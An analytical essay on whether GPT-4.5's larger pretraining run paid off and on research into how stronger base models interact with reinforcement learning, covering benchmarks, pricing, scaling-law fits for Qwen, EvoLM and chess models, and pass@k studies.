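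On SimpleQA, GPT-4.5's lower hallucination rate was largely the same gain as its higher accuracy, although OpenAI advertised it as a separate benefit. For both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, correct answers and hallucinations add up to almost exactly 100%, so both models answered nearly every question. GPT-4.5 made fewer things up because it knew more, not because it was readier to admit ignorance. By contrast, o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 44%, which leaves about 9% that it didn't attempt.

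Whether a gain counts as small also depends on how much improvement to expect from a tenfold increase. The scaling laws predict only a small fall in loss from an increase of this size and don't predict test scores, so tmychow estimated the effect on scores separately.

The estimate relies on Meta's Llama 3 family, eight text-only models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Because all eight were released within eight months of 2024, tmychow assumes that training methods barely changed between them and that differences in their scores mostly reflect pretraining compute. A line fitted to their scores against the logarithm of compute predicts the score of a model with GPT-4.5's compute, and GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded that prediction.

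As a check, tmychow started from GPT-4's actual scores and added the improvement predicted by the slope of the line. Because two years separated the models, tmychow counted better methods as extra compute, assuming a fourfold gain in efficiency per year. That gives a factor of 16 from methods and 10 from hardware, or 160 in all, and the predictions come out about the same. On a logarithmic scale, 16 is a bigger step than 10, so by this reckoning even a model exactly on trend would owe slightly more than half of its improvement over GPT-4 to better methods and the rest to the larger run.

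The essay is good evidence against the claim that scaling had broken down, but it relies on only eight models from one company, and their post-training may have suited some sizes better than others. The largest Llama, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, used roughly 4e25 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so reaching GPT-4.5 means extrapolating the trend to about six times as much compute. A reader commented under the essay that post-training had since become more effective, and perhaps more focused on the tests, which makes generations of models hard to compare without their base models.

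Being on trend also doesn't prove that a model was worth its price. Jack Whitaker, who worked on the essay with tmychow, argued in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025) that critics had mistaken a logarithmic curve for a failure, since doubling compute was never going to double scores. That answers critics who thought the scaling law had stopped working, but not those who thought the price too high, because each further gain on a logarithmic curve costs more than the last. If one ten-point gain costs \$100 million in compute, the next costs about \$1 billion and the one after that \$10 billion.

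### The comparison with reasoning models

The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics by a wide margin, but they had heavy RL on graded tasks and GPT-4.5 had none. Their lead is therefore evidence about the value of RL, but it provides little evidence about what pretraining adds.

The reasoning models also used more inference compute on each answer. Chen described the choice to Kantrowitz as a fundamental trade-off between a model that responds immediately and one that may think for several minutes first. Which model was cheaper to use therefore can't be judged from price per token alone. A GPT-4.5 token cost 2.5 times as much as an o1 token, so o1 was cheaper for a given answer only if it wrote fewer than 2.5 times as many tokens, and a long chain of thought can easily exceed that. The case is clearer for o3-mini, which tmychow puts at a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's price, because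 it could write many more tokens and still be cheaper.

The choice of tests mattered too. Mathematics and code dominated the discussion, and these are the subjects in which a program can check an answer, which makes them the easiest to train with RL. On SimpleQA, where thinking for longer can't supply a fact that the model never learned, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5%, o1 47% and o3-mini 15%. A critic who had looked only at that test might have concluded that reasoning was the dead end. (Factual recall isn't a neutral test either, since a small model with a search engine can look many facts up.)

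Even within coding, GPT-4.5's results were mixed. On SWE-Lancer, it did three times as well as o3-mini, and in OpenAI's April figures it also earned more than o1, \$186,000 against \$160,000. The evaluator METR tested an early version on longer autonomous tasks and placed it between GPT-4o and o1, with a time horizon of about 30 minutes. METR ran these tests with software tuned for o1, which may have lowered GPT-4.5's result.

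The lack of RL excuses much of GPT-4.5's weak performance, but not its results against other models that answered without a chain of thought. Willison reports that GPT-4.5 scored 45% on a coding test by the developer Paul Gauthier, about twice GPT-4o's 23%. But DeepSeek's V3 scored 48%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60% with its thinking switched off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an imperfect comparison because Anthropic had trained it to reason, and some of that training may carry over to its instant answers.

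The hardest result to explain away came from OpenAI's own GPT-4.1, released on 14 April 2025. Like GPT-4.5, it isn't a reasoning model, and it cost \$2 per million input tokens and \$8 per million output tokens. It scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 16.6 points above GPT-4.5 according to the table in OpenAI's announcement, although the text gives the lead as 26.6 points. On AIME it scored 48.1%, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 stayed ahead on GPQA, by 69.5% to 66.3%, and on most instruction-following tests, including OpenAI's own hard set, where its 54.0% also beat o1 and o3-mini.

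OpenAI hasn't fully explained how it trained GPT-4.1, but it said it trained the model specifically for some coding skills. For developers who mainly wanted better code, that kind of training evidently helped more than making the pretraining run ten times larger, and users paid a small fraction of the price. This supports the critics on value for money. It would support the stronger claim only if GPT-4.5, given the same coding training, had failed to improve on GPT-4.1, and no one has published a test of that.

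### Taste and the poll

Defenders of GPT-4.5 often said that its best qualities didn't show up in benchmarks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned at launch that it "won't crush benchmarks" and called it a different kind of intelligence. Karpathy's poll asked people to judge writing directly, which should have helped this defence, but the results counted against GPT-4.5.

It was still a weak test. The prompts asked for humorous pieces, which don't show whether a model knows more or makes fewer factual mistakes. Each model gave one answer to each of five prompts, so a lucky or unlucky joke could decide a fifth of the result, however many people voted. OpenAI's testers judged a wider range of queries and preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in all three categories. But they were working for a company with an interest in the outcome, and a 57% preference for GPT-4.5 still means that GPT-4o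 won 43% of the time.

Karpathy's explanation, that discerning readers saw an improvement which others missed, may be right, since a skilled editor notices things that a casual reader doesn't. But it is hard to test, because any unfavourable vote can be blamed on the voters. The comparison would be more convincing if judges had first shown that they could agree on good writing without knowing which model had produced it. Lambert argued similarly in Interconnects that people deeply invested in AI progress were as likely to persuade themselves that a model was better as to perceive a real improvement.

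Even a fair vote on writing would have measured post-training along with pretraining. Tone, length and format depend heavily on post-training, and GPT-4o had been through more rounds of it. The poll is decent evidence that many users wouldn't pay 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's writing, but we can't infer much from it about the base model.

### Price, speed and withdrawal

The critics were right that GPT-4.5 was expensive, at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. It was also slow. Willison waited 112 seconds for it to draw a pelican on a bicycle. OpenAI had too few chips to offer it to all paying customers on the first day. In its launch post, the company called the model "not a replacement for GPT‑4o" and said it was unsure whether to keep selling it to developers.

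Lambert compared GPT-4.5's price with GPT-4's. In 2023 OpenAI charged \$30 and \$60 per million tokens for the standard version of GPT-4 and twice that for the version that could read longer texts. GPT-4.5 cost 2.5 times as much as the first and a quarter more than the second. GPT-4o cut GPT-4's prices by roughly a factor of ten in a little over a year. If GPT-4.5's price had fallen at the same rate, it would have been unremarkable in 2026. But buyers in February 2025 had to choose among the models and prices available that month, and so did OpenAI when it decided how to use its chips.

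On 14 April 2025, 46 days after the launch, OpenAI told developers that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 14 July 2025 as the shutdown date and GPT-4.1 as the recommended replacement. OpenAI's stated reason was that GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many key capabilities, at much lower cost and with less delay. According to Techzine, a spokesperson added that the company wanted to prioritize building future models.

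Some developers objected to the withdrawal on OpenAI's developer forum. One wrote that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o in their own tests but was still "far from" GPT-4.5. Another was sorry to lose GPT-4.5 but had been hesitating to use it because it was expensive. ChatGPT subscribers kept the model much longer, until OpenAI retired it there on 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

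The withdrawal shows that OpenAI thought its chips had better uses than serving GPT-4.5 to developers. This is strong evidence for the weaker claim about value, because OpenAI had the most information. It fits tmychow's own account, in which developers had moved to smaller models because other parts of training gave better results for far less money. It also fits OpenAI's later decision, which Epoch AI has examined, to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. The withdrawal is weaker evidence about whether the pretraining had worked, because a model can be better than its predecessors and useful inside the company as a teacher for smaller models, but still too expensive to sell.

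### What OpenAI's team said in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI published a video in which Altman discussed the training run with members of the team. They described a project that took about two years and at times occupied hundreds of people. No single cluster of chips was large enough, so they spread the run over several, and hardware failures were frequent in the early months. They also found a bug in widely used software for adding up numbers, which had caused several seemingly unrelated problems. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes one speaker as saying that people had liked the model "much more than we thought", though the press coverage showed little sign of this.

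The speakers' comments about data bear more directly on the dispute. They explained that compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 they had become "much more data bound" for some kinds of data, according to Lockwood's transcription. One speaker thought the current design could draw only a limited amount of insight from a given text. The team expected progress to come from many small improvements in data efficiency, 10% here and 20% there, as it had come from compute efficiency in the past. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports an estimate that language models needed about 100,000 times as much data as people to learn, which left room for such improvements.

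Critics could fairly cite this as support, because Axios had named the shortage of good data as one of the obstacles. The effect of such a shortage can be estimated with the corrected Chinchilla formula. Suppose a developer starts from a well-balanced model at 1e25 FLOP and increases the compute tenfold by enlarging only the model. The loss still falls by about 0.027, compared with 0.032 if data and model size grow together. A second tenfold increase without new data lowers it by only 0.012, compared with 0.021. A data shortage would thus have reduced the gain from GPT-4.5 modestly and the gain from the next scale-up much more. These numbers are extrapolated from much smaller models, and Lambert guessed that OpenAI had doubled the data for GPT-4.5, which would make the reduction smaller.

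The team also explained why they didn't judge a base model mainly by its test scores. A model trained on most of the internet has probably seen many test questions or similar ones, so a training change that only improves its memory can look like a gain in intelligence. They preferred to measure the model's loss on text it could not have seen. The best such text they had found was OpenAI's internal codebase, which had never been public. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single repository that holds all of a company's code.

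This helps to explain how Chen could tell Kantrowitz on launch day that OpenAI was seeing "the same returns" from scale while many users saw little improvement. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4.5's performance from earlier, smaller models, and the model matched the forecast. Users had neither the forecast nor the loss figures, which stayed private until Pachocki's post in 2026, so they judged the model by its price, its benchmarks and their own impressions. Loss can fall as predicted while the difference users notice shrinks, and the team had no formula connecting the two. One member said that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

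### Three scores out of four

GPT-4.5 supports a limited conclusion about pretraining alone. A much larger run, together with two years of better methods, produced a model that knew considerably more than GPT-4o, did better at science and mathematics without a chain of thought, and improved modestly at code. Its scores were roughly in line with the trend from smaller models. OpenAI could also have improved code and mathematics for less money in other ways, and soon did. These results do not fit the claim that pretraining had stopped working, but the claim that it was poor value in early 2025 survives most of the objections.

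Whether pretraining and RL compound is a separate question, and answering it requires the missing result for a stronger base with much RL. In OpenAI's April figures for SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o (weaker base, little RL) scored 33.2%, GPT-4.5 (stronger base, little RL) scored 38.0%, and o1 (weaker base, much RL) scored 41.0%. These labels assume that o1 is GPT-4o's base model with reasoning training added. If the gains were additive, GPT-4.5 with o1's RL would have scored 38.0 + 41.0 − 33.2, or 45.8%. A clearly higher score would have meant that the gains compound, and a clearly lower one that they partly substitute for each other. Using odds instead of percentage points barely changes this threshold, raising it to about 46%.

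AIME would have been useless for testing whether the gains compound. The three scores on it were 13.1%, 36.7% and 74.3%, so the additive prediction is 97.9%, and only a score above that could have shown compounding in percentage points. Yet AIME was one of the tests critics most often used to compare GPT-4.5 with reasoning models.

In February 2025, nobody outside OpenAI had a score on any test for a model that combined larger pretraining with reasoning training. Lambert and tmychow both expected larger base models to gain more from RL. Their critics could equally suppose that RL would make a large base model unnecessary. GPT-4.5 was the obvious model to test this on, but OpenAI released it without reasoning training, so both sides had to argue from other evidence.

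## Whether larger base models gain more from reinforcement learning

OpenAI never published the fourth score that would have settled the question for GPT-4.5, but researchers working with smaller models can measure all four. Their results depend on whether the stronger base model had more parameters, more pretraining text, or a lower pretraining loss.

### Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

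The widest range of sizes comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They applied GRPO to seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training set held over 50,000 mathematics problems, ordered from easy to hard, and the main test was 500 problems held back from the same source. They repeated each configuration three times and fitted this law to the share of test problems that a model failed, $F$:

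$$\ln F = -k(N)\,\ln C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

$C$ is the RL compute, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $E(N)$ sets the height of each model's line. The slope $k(N)$ is the model's learning efficiency. It rises with size but never exceeds $K_{\max}$, and it reaches half that limit at $N_0$ parameters.

The fit to base models of up to 32 billion parameters gives $K_{\max}$ = 0.152 and $N_0$ = 17.4 billion. A model with 7 billion parameters has a $k$ of 0.044, so ten times the RL compute cuts its failures by 10% (a factor of $10^{-0.044}$, or 0.90). The same increase cuts failures by 20% at 32 billion parameters, by 25% at 72 billion, and by at most 30% however large the model is.

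Tan and colleagues left the 72B model out of this fit and used it to test the law's predictions. The predicted slope closely matched the measured slope. This tested only how fast the model improves. The law can't predict how well a new model scores, because it has no formula for $E(N)$ and so can't predict where the model's line starts.

A steeper slope in failures suggests compounding, but the gain in percentage points measures this more directly. An appendix to the paper estimates that gain by fitting a second, S-shaped formula to the first 30% of each base model's training. Subtracting the estimated gains from the models' scores after full training gives rough starting scores, which can then be used to calculate the change in the odds of success.

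| Base model | Fewer failures per tenfold RL compute | Estimated total gain from RL | Score after RL | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 5% | 7 points | 18% | 1.8 |
| 7B | 10% | 19 points | 34% | 2.9 |
| 14B | 14% | 25 points | 45% | 3.3 |
| 32B | 20% | 33 points | 54% | 4.4 |
| 72B | 25% | 31 points | 61% | 3.6 |

Up to 32 billion parameters, larger models gained more by every measure in the table. This is good evidence of compounding, and it doesn't depend on the scale used to measure the gains. Versions of the models already trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern, so the larger models weren't merely learning to present their answers properly.

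The 72-billion-parameter model, however, gained slightly less than the 32-billion-parameter model in both points and odds, although RL removed a slightly larger share of its failures. The estimates are rough, so the safest reading is that the two gained about equally.

The larger model also wasn't always better at equal compute. The 32B model led the 72B model early in training because each step took less compute, so it had completed more steps, but the 72B model later overtook it. A developer with little compute for RL would therefore have done better with the smaller model. If training problems are scarce and compute isn't, the larger model is the better choice, because it scored higher at every number of problems.

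Among the smaller models, part of the compounding may come from the difficulty of the problems, since a weak model learns nothing from problems it always fails. Easier problems might have narrowed the gap. But the advantage of a stronger base is still real for a developer who wants a model to solve hard problems.

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fit the results, but $K_{\max}$ was 0.07 to 0.09, compared with 0.13 to 0.15 for the matching Qwen models. By these fits, the 70B Llama learned more slowly than a Qwen model less than half its size. The Llama peaked at about 50% on the test, while the largest Qwen reached about 59%. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much models gain from RL unless they share the same pretraining.

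### General text and mathematical text

To study pretraining itself, researchers have to train their own base models, which limits them to small ones. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models, most of them with 1 or 4 billion parameters. For the comparison below, they pretrained each model on between 80 and 320 billion tokens of educational web text, then on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 worked problems, followed by RL on a different 100,000. The scores average two mathematics tests, GSM8K-Platinum (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

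| Parameters | Tokens of web text | Before RL | After RL | Gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 points | 1.6 |
| 1B | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 points | 1.4 |
| 1B | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 points | 1.5 |
| 4B | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 points | 1.5 |
| 4B | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 points | 1.4 |

These gains are close to additive. The best base model started with nearly twice the score of the others, yet RL added about as many points to it as to the 1B models. Its gain in odds was the smallest, though the differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that a 4B model gained no more from RL than a 1B model pretrained on the same text. A fourfold difference in size may be too small to show the trend seen in the Qwen results, which cover a much wider range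 of sizes.

By contrast, RL added more when Qi and colleagues increased the amount of mathematical text. They took the 1B model pretrained on 160 billion tokens and trained it on between 0 and 42 billion tokens of mathematics before fine-tuning. With no mathematics, the model scored worse after RL than before it when they took the most common of 16 answers.

Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect, with RL adding less when the model had seen more examples or gone through them more times. The two parts of post-training therefore substitute for each other, which complicates comparisons of base models. If one company fine-tunes more heavily than another, its RL will look less effective even if the base models are equally good.

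Mathematical text can also make up for a lack of general pretraining. In the *EvoLM* experiments, the 1B model scored 6% on GSM8K-Platinum after fine-tuning alone, and 21% when it had first trained on the best mix of mathematics and web text. This effect is relevant to a result that seems to count against large base models. In June 2026, the researcher Hugh Zhang reported that fine-tuning and RL had taken GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, to 24% on GSM8K, close to the score of a fine-tuned GPT-3 that had used over 100 times as much pretraining compute.

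Zhang's result shows that, on one narrow kind of problem, modern post-training can replace a lot of pretraining. It is a strong counterexample to the idea that RL is useful only with a large base model. But it compares a weak base model trained with RL to a strong one that was only fine-tuned. Without GPT-3's score after the same RL, it can't show whether the gains compound.

### A law that joins pretraining loss and RL

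The chess experiments of Shen and colleagues come closest to measuring how compounding depends on the strength of the base model. The researchers pretrained models on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess, written in a notation with 81 different tokens. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In the RL stage, a model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of a puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran RL from 36 starting points, with models of four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

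For puzzles of intermediate difficulty, they found that a model's score after RL follows

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss on games the model hasn't seen, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed amount of RL compute, set at 1e20 FLOP. The first term is the expected score after exactly that much RL:

$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.9\,e^{-12.85L}$$

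The second term adjusts the score for the amount of RL, and $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. If we ignore the small constant, $f$ doubles each time the loss falls by 0.054.

The slope $g$ rises with both pretraining tokens and model size, but more with tokens. When the researchers refitted the law with one model size left out each time, ten times the tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, while ten times the parameters added 0.4 to 1.4. A model with more pretraining therefore improves faster in percentage points, which is the "learns faster" form of compounding.

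Shen and colleagues also fitted $f$ at other amounts of RL compute and fitted the score before RL in a similar way. These formulas give predicted scores for bases of different strengths, and this table uses three losses as examples.

| Pretraining loss | Before RL | 1e18 FLOP of RL | 1e19 | 1e20 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.8% | 5.4% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 5 points |
| 0.50 | 10.4% | 16.6% | 20.4% | 24.2% | 14 points |
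| 0.45 | 17.0% | 32.4% | 37.7% | 43.1% | 26 points |

In percentage points, the gains compound strongly, since the best base gains five times as much as the worst. They also compound in odds of success, but less strongly. Over the whole of RL, the odds multiply by 2.5 for the weakest base, 2.8 for the middle one and 3.7 for the strongest. But from 1e18 to 1e20 FLOP, they rise by a factor of 1.7 for the weakest base and 1.6 for the other two, so the stronger bases' advantage in odds comes almost entirely early in RL.

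The formulas are also least reliable for the early part of RL. Pretraining loss predicts scores after heavy RL very well, but it explains only about 70% of the variation in scores before RL, and any error in the starting score produces an equal error in the total gain. The conclusion in percentage points is secure because the differences are so large, but the conclusion in odds could change with a better fit.

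A small experiment with a language model in the same paper supports the chess results. The researchers pretrained a 1B model, saved it at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Versions with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. This seems to conflict with *EvoLM*, where more pretraining on web text made little difference to the gain from RL. The most likely explanation is the choice of text, since 70% of this model's pretraining data was mathematics. Both results make sense if pretraining increases the gain from RL mainly when it covers the skills that RL will train.

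### Whether stronger bases have higher ceilings

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues applied the same RL recipe to a model with 8 billion parameters and to Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results to estimate its performance ceiling. The larger model had a higher estimated ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's performance with about a sixth of the RL compute.

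This supports both the higher ceiling and the more efficient use of RL compute. It doesn't show how much of either came from size, because the two models belong to different generations and differ in design and pretraining.

Shen and colleagues could isolate the effect of pretraining on the ceiling only for their 20M-parameter models, because they trained no others long enough for the curves to level off. Across ten versions with different amounts of pretraining, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss accounted for 90% of that variation. All ten had the same number of parameters, so the higher ceilings came from more pretraining text, not from larger size. The researchers estimate that measuring ceilings for the larger chess models would take about ten times as much RL compute per run.

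### How to split a fixed budget

If a developer has a fixed amount of compute, more RL means less pretraining. The split is best when an extra unit of compute would raise the score by the same amount in either stage. With a scaling law that covers both stages, a developer can look for that point without training a model at each split.

Suppose a chess model of fixed size has a budget of 5e19 FLOP, excluding the small cost of fine-tuning. After 4e19 FLOP of pretraining, its loss is 0.50, of which 0.03 comes from having seen too few games. In the chess fit, that part of the loss is proportional to $T^{-0.679}$, so doubling the tokens removes 37% of it. The rest of the loss stays the same because the model's size doesn't change. The formulas give the scores below for this budget and for one ten times larger.

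| Share of compute spent on RL | Score with 5e19 FLOP | Score with 5e20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.9% | 29.2% |
| 25% | 20.4% | 32.0% |
| 50% | 19.2% | 32.6% |
| 70% | 16.4% | 31.9% |

With the smaller budget, the best share for RL is about a quarter. At 5% the model has too little RL to make use of its pretraining, and at 70% its base is too weak. With the larger budget, the best share is just under half. The model has then trained on so many games that little of its remaining loss is due to limited data, so more pretraining can't reduce it much further, while RL still adds about four points with every tenfold increase. The best share for RL therefore grows with the budget because pretraining a model of fixed size reaches diminishing returns sooner than RL does.

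The exact split matters less than it might seem from the table's best values. With the larger budget, spending a quarter on RL scores only 0.6 points lower than spending half. Shen and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of splits came close to the best score, although the whole range moved upwards as the budget grew.

A developer with ten times the compute would normally train a larger model too, which takes more pretraining compute. Shen and colleagues searched for the best combination of model size, tokens and RL at 260 budgets between 1e17 and 1e21 FLOP. The best RL share rose much more slowly than in the fixed-size example, from about 20% at budgets where a 50M-parameter model was best to about 28% where a 680M-parameter model was best. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed close to the best ratio for pretraining alone, so planning for RL didn't require a different kind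 of base model.

These are shares of operations, not of spending. Shen and colleagues estimate that RL takes $10N$ operations for every token in a rollout, including $2N$ for comparing the model with an earlier version of itself, on top of generation and training. Because generation uses the chips inefficiently, a 28% share of operations would probably be a larger share of spending.

### Where the chess law breaks down

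Under the law, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. That can't continue indefinitely, since no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. According to the chess fit, a perfect predictor of human games would have a loss of 0.412. The formulas give such a model a score of 55% after 1e18 FLOP of RL and 68% after 1e20, a gain of nearly seven points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the score would pass 100% before 1e25 FLOP.

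The real curve would bend long before that point, with each tenfold increase adding less. RL would then have diminishing returns of its own, which would weaken the case for giving it an ever larger share of the budget. The rise from 20% to 28% comes from models that still fail many of the puzzles, so it would be a mistake to extend it by six orders of magnitude and conclude that a frontier developer should spend most of its compute on RL.

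The predictions also become less accurate for models larger than those used to make them. When Shen and colleagues left out one of the three smaller sizes and predicted its results from the rest, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points. When they left out the largest, the 680M model, the error rose to 4.8 points, even though that model is only 3.4 times larger than the next one down. They treat 4.8 points as the minimum error to expect for any model above 680M.

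### Model size without pretraining

Language-model experiments can't fully separate the effect of size on RL from its effect on pretraining, because a larger model is usually better after pretraining. Game-playing agents trained from scratch, without pretraining, avoid this problem. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained such agents at Google DeepMind on two video games, Starpilot (a side-scrolling shooter) and Craftax (a game of exploration and survival). For each of several compute budgets, they trained networks of different sizes and recorded which performed best.

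The best network size, measured in operations per game frame, grew as compute to the power of 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax. With ten times the RL compute, the network should therefore be about 2.7 times larger and train on about 3.7 times as many frames. These exponents are fairly close to the 0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for pretraining language models.

If the best network size grows with the RL compute budget, a smaller network scores higher at a small budget and a larger one scores higher at a large budget. The larger network then gains more between the two budgets on any scale that preserves the order of the scores, because the ranking has reversed. This is clear evidence that size and RL compute make each other more valuable. These networks had no pretraining, so the result is not evidence about pretraining's effect. It does add to the Qwen results by showing that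 a larger network can benefit more from RL for reasons unrelated to what it learned in pretraining.

Even here the pattern did not always hold. In Craftax, the best model size briefly shrank as the compute budget rose from 1e14 to 3e14 FLOP. Zheng and colleagues link this to a known RL problem in which progress on one part of a task holds up learning on the others, and they doubt that every RL task has a scaling law. They also found that average game scores were too erratic to extrapolate. But ratings based on which of two agents scored higher, like those used for chess players, gave smooth trends up to 100 times the compute used in the fit.

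### From chess and school mathematics to frontier models

The experiments are consistent enough to rule out the simplest claim against compounding, that RL adds the same amount whatever the base model. The evidence for compounding is clearest where the stronger model had a much lower loss on relevant text, or where model sizes ranged from very small to moderately large. Gains were roughly additive where models differed modestly in size, or where a small model was trained on more general text.

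Frontier models differ from all of these in scale. The chess runs used around 1e20 FLOP of RL at most, while a frontier model's total training can approach 1e26, up to a million times more. Chess is also simpler than the tasks language models face, since its rules fit in a few lines, a program can check every move, and a player needs no knowledge of the world. Shen and colleagues therefore present their numbers as a description of how pretraining and RL interact in a controlled setting, not as forecasts for language models.

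School and competition mathematics is closer to what frontier developers train on, but it is only one subject. After RL on mathematics, Tan and colleagues found improvement on other mathematics tests and almost none on code or science questions. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. If RL on one subject improves performance on others so little, compounding in mathematics doesn't show that a stronger base will gain more from RL on legal work or long software projects. Developers would have to measure each separately.

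The levelling-off in the Qwen experiment is the most relevant result for very large models. If its formula held beyond 72 billion parameters, a model with a trillion would have a learning efficiency only about 22% higher than the 72B model's, whereas going from 3 to 32 billion more than quadrupled it. Frontier models would then already have most of the compounding available from size alone, and any more would have to come from better pretraining data or methods. The slowdown is plausible, but only one Qwen model in the experiment was larger than 32 billion parameters, so its limit is mostly an assumption built into the formula. Estimates of $N_0$ also range from 8.5 to 28 billion, depending on the model family and the fit.

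## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones

Measuring how much RL improves a base model doesn't show whether RL added new abilities or only made the model more reliable at things the base could already do occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, the base limits what RL can achieve, and once a model nears that limit, more RL would help only with a better base. If RL can also add abilities that the base lacked, developers could keep improving the same base for much longer. Even a firm limit wouldn't prove that the gains from pretraining and RL compound, because a stronger base may also start closer to its limit.

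### Success in one attempt and in many

To find out what a model can do occasionally, researchers give it many attempts at each problem. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers generate $n$ attempts per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts would include at least one correct one, which is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The benchmark score is the average of this value over all the problems.

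Suppose half the problems in a test are moderate and half are hard. A base model solves a moderate problem 30% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. RL raises the success rate on moderate problems to 80% but lowers it on hard ones to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 51% |
| 256 | 96% | 61% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt. With 256 attempts, the base model does better overall because it solves 92% of the hard problems, while the trained model solves only 23%.

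### Base models that overtook their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They used six mathematics benchmarks to compare Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion against RL-trained versions of the same models. The trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. Tests of programming and of mathematics with images gave similar results.

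They also trained the 7B Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, using GRPO, and followed its scores.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

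Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, which lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, and pass@256 on the new problems fell by another 4 points. By the end, the model had been through the training set about 29 times, so some of the drop in pass@256 may come from repeated training on too few problems rather than from RL itself.

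The evidence that RL added little is stronger than the evidence that it took much away. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those. Replacing GRPO with any of five other RL algorithms made little difference. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised the scores at every $k$, so the small model could evidently learn to solve more problems, but it didn't learn this from its own attempts.

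Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how RL can remove a rare ability without penalising it. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer. These groups give GRPO no training signal, but updates on easier problems still change the model, and it can lose the rare solution before training has reinforced it. Zhou applied RL only to problems that the base model had solved at least once in eight attempts, and kept the model close to its base on the rest. This improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO, so the training recipe causes at least part of the loss.

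### Lucky guesses

Pass@k usually counts any correct final answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also sound. An 8-billion-parameter model checked each solution several times.

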